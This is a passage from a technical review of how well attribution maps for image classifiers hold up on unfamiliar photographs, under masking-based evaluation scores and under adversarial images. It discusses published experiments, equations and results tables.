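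| Grid, existing search | 0.683 / 0.032 | 0.410 / 0.024 | 0.130 / 0.044 | 0.161 / 0.019 |
| SEEDS, existing search | 0.666 / 0.024 | 0.450 / 0.016 | 0.322 / 0.030 | 0.320 / 0.017 |
| SEEDS, with uncertainty | 0.699 / 0.029 | 0.511 / 0.015 | 0.355 / 0.029 | 0.331 / 0.017 |
| SLICO, existing search | 0.725 / 0.027 | 0.523 / 0.017 | 0.311 / 0.026 | 0.368 / 0.018 |
| SLICO, with uncertainty | 0.737 / 0.027 | 0.556 / 0.016 | 0.349 / 0.026 | 0.380 / 0.017 |

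Gupta and colleagues write that insertion and deletion scores drop by up to 40%. That matches the largest fall in insertion score for the existing search on North American Birds, but on the other two sets its insertion scores fell by 49% to 81%. Deletion scores mostly fell too, which counts as an improvement.

The uncertainty term recovered only part of the loss, so the paper's phrase "closing the robustness gap" is too strong. With SEEDS regions, the existing search's insertion score fell by 0.216 from CUB to North American Birds, and the new term recovered 0.062 of that, or 28%. With SLICO regions, it recovered 16%. It recovered about 9% on the CIFAR-100 objects and 3% on the altered birds.

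In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues made attribution maps for Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a written phrase. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, as the in-distribution set. The other sets were CIFAR-100 (related), iNaturalist's species photographs (unrelated), and COCO images that had been blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. They compared their method with Visual Precision Search, an existing subset search for object detectors.

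| Regions and method | COCO | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | Altered COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDS, existing search | 0.288 / 0.059 | 0.069 / 0.032 | 0.088 / 0.004 | 0.067 / 0.029 |
| SEEDS, with uncertainty | 0.306 / 0.094 | 0.131 / 0.094 | 0.098 / 0.061 | 0.141 / 0.036 |
| SLICO, existing search | 0.351 / 0.073 | 0.086 / 0.028 | 0.095 / 0.035 | 0.044 / 0.030 |
| SLICO, with uncertainty | 0.373 / 0.126 | 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.103 / 0.058 | 0.088 / 0.026 |

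Here the uncertainty term improved insertion in every comparison but worsened deletion in seven of eight. Revealing the regions ranked highest with the term helps the detector identify the object more, but removing them hurts detection less. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave it for later work.

### A less confident network scores lower

An insertion score depends on the network's confidence as well as on the ranking. Suppose the class probability rises in a straight line to its final value $c$ when 20% of the pixels are visible, then stays there. The area under the curve is

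$$\tfrac12(0.2)\,c+0.8\,c=0.9\,c$$

A photograph with $c=0.9$ scores 0.81 and one with $c=0.3$ scores 0.27. The second score is two thirds lower, although both rankings place all the evidence within the first fifth of the image. Networks are often less confident on unfamiliar photographs, so insertion scores should fall on them even if the maps are just as good.

The deletion score also scales with confidence. If the probability falls from $c$ to zero over the first 20% of pixels removed, the area is $0.1c$, or 0.09 for the confident photograph and 0.03 for the other. Lower confidence thus makes insertion look worse and deletion look better. Most of the bird results show this pattern, whereas a worse ranking should have raised the deletion score.

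Gupta and colleagues don't control for this. They don't report accuracy, final confidence, scores divided by $c$ or scores for a random ranking, any of which would have helped. Dividing their average insertion score by their average deletion score gives a crude check, because $c$ cancels if both curves scale with it. For the existing search with superpixels, this ratio is about 27 on CUB and between 28 and 31 on North American Birds, so lower confidence could account for that whole fall. The ratio is only 19 to 21 on the altered birds and 11 to 12 on the CIFAR-100 objects. With the grid, it falls from 21 on CUB to 17, 8 and 3 on the three other sets. Lower confidence alone probably doesn't explain these drops in the ratio, though ratios of averages are unreliable when the deletion scores are this small.

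The comparison between methods is sounder, because every method in a column explains the same network on the same photographs, so $c$ is equal. The modest gains in insertion from the uncertainty term are therefore real, whatever caused the larger fall.

It is also unclear what a good map of a CIFAR-100 object would show. A classifier whose only labels are bird species must label a sweet pepper as a bird, just as the ImageNet classifier had to assign one of its labels to an El Greco painting. Gupta and colleagues write that a network that outputs "cat" should highlight ears and whiskers even when the picture shows a dog. However, a faithful map should highlight them only if they produced that output.

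### Half-covered photographs

Dividing by $c$ would leave another problem, since insertion and deletion feed the network images with large parts missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. The original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

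A deletion curve can therefore fall steeply because the image has become strange, and not because the removed pixels mattered. The RemOve And Retrain test, or ROAR, tries to separate the two:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
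4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

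On real photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and usually did worse. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

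A drawback of retraining is that it tests new networks rather than the one the map was supposed to explain. If the original relied on a bird's beak, a new one may learn to use the feet once the beak is missing. Accuracy then stays high, and a map that correctly highlighted the beak gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognize this problem with redundant evidence and suggest testing many levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows where the last copy of the information disappeared. This reveals redundancy but doesn't identify which copy the original network used.

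The difficulty is worse for unfamiliar photographs. Running ROAR on North American Birds would require training networks on that dataset, so its photographs would no longer be unfamiliar to them.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this diagnosis. They argue that, for one particular trained network, the cause of the drop in confidence is unambiguous, because replacing some features made that network less confident. A network trained on such masked inputs would be a different network.

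Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. Training doesn't include masked inputs, so the network's response to them depends heavily on its random starting weights and on settings such as the strength of a penalty. They give the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol, so every importance score depends on the network's response to a symbol that never occurred in training.

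Their remedy is to train the network on masked inputs too. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on unmasked texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

The explanation scores also changed a lot. Hase and colleagues used sufficiency, the loss of confidence when only the chosen words remain, and comprehensiveness, the loss when they are removed. These measures are similar to insertion and deletion. In one experiment, they tried many random selections of words and kept the best. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ordinary network's sufficiency was −1.5 points, meaning it was slightly more confident with most of the words hidden than with the whole text. After training on masked texts, it was 15.4. On the yes-or-no questions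 of BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

Both changes count as worse scores, but Hase and colleagues reasonably prefer the second set of networks. They think an ordinary network is easier to push to extreme confidence with unfamiliar inputs, so a search can find selections that score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The same could happen when subset selection searches among half-covered photographs.

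These experiments used text classifiers, so the size of the effect on images is unknown. Only people who can train the network can use the remedy. Even then, a classifier trained on masked photographs of familiar birds has not been trained on masked photographs of unfamiliar birds.

### Scores that reward blurry maps

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map highlights a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The network may learn to recognize the hole, and a precise map would then score worse than it should. A later version of the test, ROAD (Remove and Debias, 2022), was designed to reduce this problem.

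Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They took finished maps and blurred them, or replaced each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise:

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

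$A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ is the processed map, $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, and $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another for a given image $X$. Song and colleagues compared the maps before and after processing on three datasets, with 81 comparisons for each operation. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Taking the nearby maximum improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76.

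Blurring removes noise, so a blurred map could be better for ranking pixels. The inequality limits how much information a map contains, but not how well a simple ranking uses it. Another experiment by Song and colleagues is harder for a defender of the two scores to answer. On CUB, they removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy with scattered pixels missing and 28.2% with the rectangle missing. ROAR would therefore score the rectangle as a much better explanation, although both are worthless as explanations because neither depends on the network.

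This also casts some doubt on the ranking in the original ROAR paper. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from the compact shape of their masks, so a random mask of similar compactness would be a fairer baseline.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, and not ranking methods by these scores alone. They mention two newer tests, GOAR (2023) and F-Fidelity (2025), but did not try them. A cautious evaluation on unfamiliar photographs would at least divide insertion scores by the final confidence, use several kinds of filling, and include random rankings as coarse as the maps.

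### Whether a map warns of unfamiliar input

Even a map that scores poorly could be useful if it looked odd enough to make people suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether maps reveal that a network is handling images it wasn't trained for. They took 190 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. For each, they compared the map from a network trained on clothes with maps from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet.

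They measured how similar the maps looked with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, and used rank correlation to compare the order of the pixels. For integrated gradients, the maps from the clothes network and the ImageNet network had a structural similarity of 0.67 and a rank correlation of −0.002. For guided backpropagation, the values were 0.80 and 0.25. A viewer would see a plausible outline of a shirt in both maps, although the order of its pixels was largely unrelated between the two networks. The maps looked much less alike for PatternAttribution, one of the 15 methods compared, with a similarity of only 0.12.

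The low rank correlations aren't a practical warning of unfamiliar input, because computing them requires a network trained on the right kind of image, and anyone who had that network would use it instead. A low correlation also need not indicate unfamiliar input, since two networks trained on the same images of clothes from different random starts might rank pixels differently.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs with the network's answers and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. With a sound network, the median rating was 4 for gradient and SmoothGrad maps and 3 for integrated gradients. With a network that had learned to rely on backgrounds, the median fell to 2 for gradient and SmoothGrad maps and stayed at 3 for integrated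 gradients. Some people still recommended this network, although most said that the maps did not highlight what they expected.

In the out-of-distribution condition, the dogs belonged to breeds that the network had not been trained to predict. Participants declined to recommend the classifier, citing its wrong labels rather than the maps. The design made this likely, because the classifier could only mislabel these breeds and participants could see the labels. The study shows that people use obvious errors, but not what they would do with tissue slides or bird species they can't identify, where they couldn't tell whether a label was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues raise the same doubt about tasks in which participants have no expertise.

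### Training for consistent evidence

Jiao and colleagues try to change the network instead of the map. If a classifier recognizes a motorcycle by its wheel, it should still use the wheel after somebody flips the photograph. They search the original photograph for regions and stop when the selected ones alone give the class a probability of 0.7. They then flip or rotate the photograph and train the network to prefer the corresponding regions in the same order. The main penalty is

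$$\text{average over } i \text{ and } r \text{ of}\;\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big)$$

Here $r_i^*$ is the region that should come next at step $i$, $r$ is any other remaining candidate, and $q_i$ is the search score after adding a region. The penalty is zero when the score for $r_i^*$ exceeds the score for $r$ by at least the margin $\delta$. A further penalty applies if the selected regions together do not reach the 0.7 threshold in the transformed image. Jiao and colleagues skip photographs that the network misclassifies, classifies with low confidence, or needs a large area to recognize, because the search gives poor guidance on them.

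After this training, a vision transformer's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell slightly, from 93.60% to 93.32%. The overlap between its selected regions before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, insertion rose from 0.450 to 0.684, and deletion fell from 0.136 to 0.052. These improvements are partly a direct result of the training method, which uses partly covered images, much as Hase and colleagues trained on masked text, and rewards high confidence on the selected regions. Insertion rises because the network has learned to handle such images. With Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method that the training did not use, the pointing game score barely changed, from 86.6% to 86.4%.

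Accuracy on geometrically altered ImageNet photographs (cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled) rose by an average of 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points, respectively.

Jiao and colleagues also tested a transformer on several shifted image collections. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings, ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, and ImageNet-SD contains images generated by a diffusion model. The gradient-map column refers to GC, an earlier method that trains for consistent maps without a search.

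| Accuracy (%) | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Consistent gradient maps | Consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.44 | 82.15 | 82.51 | 82.58 |
| ObjectNet | 36.13 | 36.55 | 38.78 | 40.87 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.43 | 29.29 | 36.70 | 36.74 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.73 | 32.70 | 35.72 | 36.29 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.00 | 19.59 | 18.13 | 21.09 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 28.51 | 27.78 | 29.86 | 30.08 |
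| ImageNet-SD | 61.33 | 61.04 | 63.34 | 63.41 |

Training for consistency seems to help. On sketches, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about six points, while both kinds of consistency training raised it by a little over one. But the results on sketches hardly support the paper's main claim that faithful maps give better guidance than gradient maps. The advantage on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.04 points, or about 20 of its 50,000 images. It is larger on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which both consist of photographs.

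Training for consistent explanations across data sources does not always help either. In the same comparison, DRE, a 2023 method that trains for such consistency under distribution shift, lowered accuracy to 78.77% on ImageNet and 33.20% on sketches, though its inventors might have tuned it better than their competitors did. The preprint by Jiao and colleagues is also unfinished. It still contains drafting notes, and it gives three different values for the average area of the trained network's maps (24%, 31% and 37%) in what appears to be the same setting.

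The results on the shifted collections cover only accuracy, with no scores for attribution maps, so they don't show whether the network's maps of sketches became more faithful. Plain insertion scores wouldn't settle this, because a network that recognizes more sketches is probably also more confident about them, which would raise its scores even if the rankings in its maps stayed the same.

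## Attribution maps on adversarial images

When a photograph comes from an unfamiliar source, the network's confidence changes along with the picture, which makes a poor score for its map hard to interpret. Adversarial images allow a tighter comparison. A person usually sees the same picture before and after, and whoever makes the image can choose whether the network's answer changes too. Experiments have produced three different results:

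- The answer stays the same, but the map changes.
- The answer changes, but the map for the correct class still marks the right object.
- The answer changes, but the map for the wrong answer looks normal or misses the altered part of the image.

### Same answer, different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a photograph that alter its attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through the layers according to how much each activation differs from its value on a reference image.

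One search reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the map in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third search changed no colour value by more than 8 brightness steps. SqueezeNet still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the focus of all three maps moved to a cloud above the truck.

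Ghorbani and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation and by the overlap between their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. The first two searches reduced both measures far more than random noise of the same size did. But noise that randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 steps still left less than 30% of the original top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The noise replaced most of the top pixels, but the maps remained clearly related.

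A viewer might not notice a change in the map even when the overlap is low. Random noise changed the maps in small pockets but left their overall shape mostly intact. Of the three measures, the shift in the centre of mass best matched the visible change. By that measure too, integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The cloud example is more alarming than the averages, but it was selected.

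Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the whole map. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one in each pair until its map resembled the other's, so that a picture of a dog had the map of a cat. In another demonstration, the new map contained the words "this explanation was manipulated".

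"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. These included integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network. Manipulating the images to alter their attribution maps never changed the predicted class, and typically changed the network's output by about 0.001. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate in ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

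### Corners in the output surface

A function of two inputs shows how a map can change so much when the output barely does:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

A network with ReLUs can compute $\max(x_1,x_2)$ exactly, as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and depends only on $x_1$, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) the output is 1.01 and depends only on $x_2$, so the gradient is (0, 1). The output has changed by 0.01, but all the attribution has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

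Integrated gradients doesn't help here. The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99) stays where $x_1$ is larger, so the attributions are (1.00, 0). For (1.00, 1.01), they are (0, 1.01).

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect through second derivatives. If $S$ is the class score and $\delta$ a small change to the image $x$, then

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

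where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. For a linear function $H$ is zero, and no perturbation can alter the map.

They also show why large images are vulnerable, using the score $S=g(w^\top x)$ with a curved function $g$. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the size of the gradient, relative to what it was, by

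$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and its weight is spread evenly over $d$ inputs, this sum is $\sqrt d$, about 55 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and 388 for a 224 by 224 one. This fits their finding that maps of the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs were harder to change than maps of ImageNet photographs.

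But this example doesn't explain how an attack can change which pixels matter. The gradient is always $g'(w^\top x)$ times $w$, so the attack multiplies every entry by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues normalize their maps before comparing them, and a normalized map of this function would not change. An attack can change which pixels matter only if the function has parts with different weights, as the maximum does.

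Dombrowski and colleagues explain this more generally. All the images that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attack that keeps the score constant moves along this surface, so it can change the gradient's direction only where the surface bends. When the output is the maximum of two inputs, the points with output 1 form two straight edges that meet at (1, 1). Moving around this corner from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) turns the gradient by 90 degrees, although the output is 1 at both points.

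To measure the bending, they replace each ReLU with a smooth version:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A small $\beta$ rounds off the corner, while a large $\beta$ brings the function close to ReLU. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby images on the same surface. Then

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

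where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient never gets too short in this neighbourhood.

For a true ReLU network $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound allows any change. Even with a small $\beta$, the bound can allow a large change, because two images that look alike can be far apart along a strongly curved surface. The theorem covers only gradient maps, although Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated other kinds just as successfully. Because it gives only an upper limit, it proves that low curvature is enough to keep a gradient map stable, but not that curvature explains every manipulated map.

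### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a repair based on the theorem. They keep the original network for predictions and compute the map from a copy in which softplus with a $\beta$ of about 1 replaces every ReLU. For the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the smoothed gradient is $(\sigma,\,1-\sigma)$ with $\sigma=1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$.

| Function used for the map | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) | Its output at (1.00, 0.99) |
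|---|---|---|---|
| Original maximum | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 1.06 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.69 |

With $\beta=1$ the map is stable, and the even split is sensible, since either input alone would give almost the same output. But the map describes the smoothed function, which returns 1.69 where the original returns 1.00 (last column). This difference can build up over many layers. Applying softplus with $\beta=1$ repeatedly, starting from zero, gives $\ln 2$, $\ln 3$, $\ln 4$ and so on, while ReLU returns zero every time. A user of smoothed maps should at least check that the smoothed copy gives the same answers as the network.

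In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps of manipulated images for all the methods tested. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could attack the smoothed map directly, but such attacks were much less successful.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, worked about as well. In the two-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives maps of roughly (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and nearly normally distributed noise. Softplus needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

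### What the faithfulness reply protects

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to treating these results as failures of the maps. The altered photograph is a different input, and its gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the score is at that input. On this view, the map faithfully describes a fragile network. The objection is correct for plain gradients. At (1.00, 1.01), slightly increasing $x_2$ raises the output, while slightly increasing $x_1$ does not. The cat-shaped gradient map of the dog is accurate in the same sense, because Dombrowski and colleagues computed the final maps on the original ReLU network.

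Researchers can still use a gradient map to study tiny changes to one image, even when the map looks strange. It shows which pixels could move the image into another class and why a further optimization step changed it in an odd direction.

It doesn't justify the more common use of maps, finding which part of the image the output depends on. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient for $x_2$ is zero, so a user may think $x_2$ is irrelevant. But if $x_1$ falls to zero, the output falls only to 0.99, because $x_2$ then determines it. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two indistinguishable scans produce the same diagnosis but their maps indicate different biopsy sites, the doctor can't rely on either map, even if both gradients are correct.

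Comparisons between images have the same problem. Someone might conclude that a network recognizes one dog breed by the ears and another by the snout, when adding random noise to an image of either breed would have changed how the map ranks pixels by importance. An audit is even more vulnerable if the person who supplies the image benefits from a map that shows nothing wrong.

Other attribution methods need a separate defence. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation don't compute the network's gradient, so a change in the gradient doesn't prove that their new maps are right. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means its attributions sum to the difference between the network's output for the image and for a baseline. But completeness doesn't determine how that sum is divided among pixels. If the difference rises from 1.00 to 1.01, the attributions for two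 pixels could change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.01) and still satisfy it.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, mention another way a changed map could be faithful. The perturbation may strengthen the evidence for the same class in a different region, and the map should then move there. An experimenter can't tell whether a map is wrong without knowing what caused the network's answer.

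### Maps for the true class after a wrong answer

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on a photograph of a dog and a cat, which they altered until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, and that of "tiger cat" fell below $10^{-16}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

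Both maps are for classes that the network didn't predict. They show that VGG-16 could still locate a dog when queried for that class. Explaining why it predicted "airliner" requires the map for "airliner", which the test didn't examine.

The probabilities also changed in a way that the maps don't show. With softmax, the difference between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so after the attack the score for "airliner" was 46 points above "boxer" and 37 above "tiger cat". Before the attack, "boxer" was the more probable of the two animals. Afterwards, "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times as probable as "boxer". The attack therefore greatly changed the evidence for the two animals, but programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, so it can show where the evidence for a class lies without showing how much there is.

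The maps may survive partly because Grad-CAM uses only one class score at a time. An attack can succeed by raising the score for "airliner", which the map for "boxer" ignores. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, treat this as a weakness of class activation maps in general. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so training a network to add the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the map for each class.

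Piland and colleagues therefore base their maps on differences between scores. They report that these maps match Grad-CAM's on networks that haven't been tampered with. For the altered photograph, a map of the difference between the "airliner" and "boxer" scores would come closer to showing why the network chose one over the other.

Selvaraju and colleagues showed one photograph, but Subramanya and colleagues ran a similar test on about 5,000. They attacked a version of VGG-19, limiting changes to 8 brightness steps, then computed Grad-CAM for the original class and drew a box around the highlighted area. The box was wrong for 66.7% of the original photographs and 67.7% of the adversarial ones. When they scaled each heatmap to a total of 1, the maps from before and after the attack shared 77% of their heat.

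True-class maps therefore survive attacks on more than one image. But two thirds of the boxes were already wrong before the attack, so the test could detect damage only in the remaining third. The stability also depends partly on attackers not targeting the map. When Subramanya and colleagues attacked the map as well as the answer, the localization error rose to 76.0% and the shared heat fell to 64%.

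Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) found in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* that the highlighted region consistently shifted under the fast gradient sign method in five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results. A map for the network's new answer should move if the evidence for that answer is elsewhere in the image, so a shift is hard to interpret without knowing which class each map explains.

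*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) argues that if an attribution map is reliable, an adversarial perturbation should mainly change the regions the map marks as important. In the paper's example, the noise didn't coincide with the regions marked by Grad-CAM or by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered versions of one image. The paper concludes that neither method reliably represents the main factors behind an output.

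However, the strength of the noise in a region is a poor guide to its effect. Faint noise on the dog's face may matter more than stronger noise on the wall behind it. Xu and colleagues' region-by-region test would be a better standard for judging the maps.

### Wrong answers with ordinary-looking maps

Some people have hoped to use attribution maps to detect adversarial images, on the theory that a fooled network will produce a strange map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. The tests covered gradient maps, class activation maps, maps predicted by a second network, and maps found by searching for a small area whose replacement lowers the class score.

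Ordinary adversarial images produced visibly different maps, but Zhang and colleagues also made images that fooled the network while their maps stayed close to the originals. Under these attacks, the network chose the intended wrong class in at least 96% of attempts. The average intersection over union between the new maps and the clean ones was above 0.5 for every method, and above 0.9 for the maps from the second network. On a skin lesion classifier, it was above 0.62.

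Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can change a network's answer without changing the attribution map because the map describes only part of how the network reaches its answer.

A normal-looking map may still be faithful, because it shows only where the evidence is. If altered pixels on a dog's face cause the answer "airliner", a faithful map for "airliner" marks the dog's face, just as the map for "boxer" did. Like the bird units that respond to an altered van, the map then accurately reflects what the fooled network is doing, but a viewer can easily misread it. The results of Zhang and colleagues are good evidence that a normal map doesn't rule out an attack, but weaker evidence that the maps are wrong.

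Subramanya and colleagues removed this ambiguity by visibly altering only a square in one corner of the picture, usually away from the main object. The square must therefore have caused the new answer. In one example, the answer changed from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball". The table shows how much of the heat for the wrong answer fell on the square, which covered 8.2% of the picture. GAIN is a network trained with human outlines of objects to make its maps more accurate.

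| Network and type of map | Ordinary attack | Attack that also targets Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, Grad-CAM | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34, Grad-CAM | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN, Grad-CAM | 37.9% | 3.2% |
| GAIN, occlusion | 80.4% | 31.6% |

Grad-CAM revealed the ordinary attacks, so it can help detect attacks by someone who hasn't planned for it. When the attack also targeted the map, Grad-CAM gave the square no more heat than a uniform map would have. These attacks were somewhat less successful at producing the wrong answer. They succeeded 78% of the time on VGG-19, compared with nearly 100% for the ordinary attack, and more than 90% of the time on the other networks.

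These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Grad-CAM shows the cause of an answer. Even if the dog's pixels also contributed to "soccer ball" once the corner had changed, a map that leaves out the corner doesn't show why the model's answer changed from "bulldog".

A likely reason is that each cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid receives input from a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers in the heatmap. An alteration in the corner can therefore change the activations in the cells covering the dog, and the map will highlight the dog.

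Occlusion maps, made here with a small black square, have their own problems with partly covered images. But they directly test how a region affects the score, and they still gave the altered corner about four times its proportional share of the heat. They may have missed some of the corner's effect because the black square was much smaller than the altered square, so the uncovered part could keep the score high.

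Zhang and colleagues found that images made to deceive one kind of map often didn't deceive another, and they suggest combining several kinds as a defence. The occlusion results only partly support this. The attack on Grad-CAM did carry over to occlusion, since the heat on the corner fell from 80% to 32%, but a user who compared the two maps would still have seen a conflict worth investigating.

### Training for steadier maps

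Adversarial training trains a model to keep its answer stable under small input changes, but the attribution map can still change if the gradient does. For example, the function $f(x)=0.01\sin(100x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so no attack can change its output much. But its gradient, $\cos(100x)$, goes from 1 to −1 when $x$ moves from 0 to about 0.03.

Making the gradient smaller doesn't by itself make its direction more stable either. In Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem, curvature is the second derivative along the surface divided by the gradient's length. If training shrinks both by the same factor, the gradient's direction is as unstable as before, and if it shrinks only the gradient, the direction becomes less stable.

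Training for robustness seems to improve attribution maps. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which penalizing large input gradients made networks more robust and their maps more coherent. Other researchers found that adversarial training steers networks towards shapes that people also use. A more direct method, IG-NORM, penalizes any difference between the integrated gradients of an image and those of its altered version.

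The same review objects that these techniques keep a map stable without ensuring that the network uses the right features. A classifier that always relies on a watermark, for example, would have a very stable map. This is a fair objection to treating stability as a sign of a good network, but not to the map itself, because someone could use a faithful and stable map to discover that the classifier relies on the watermark.

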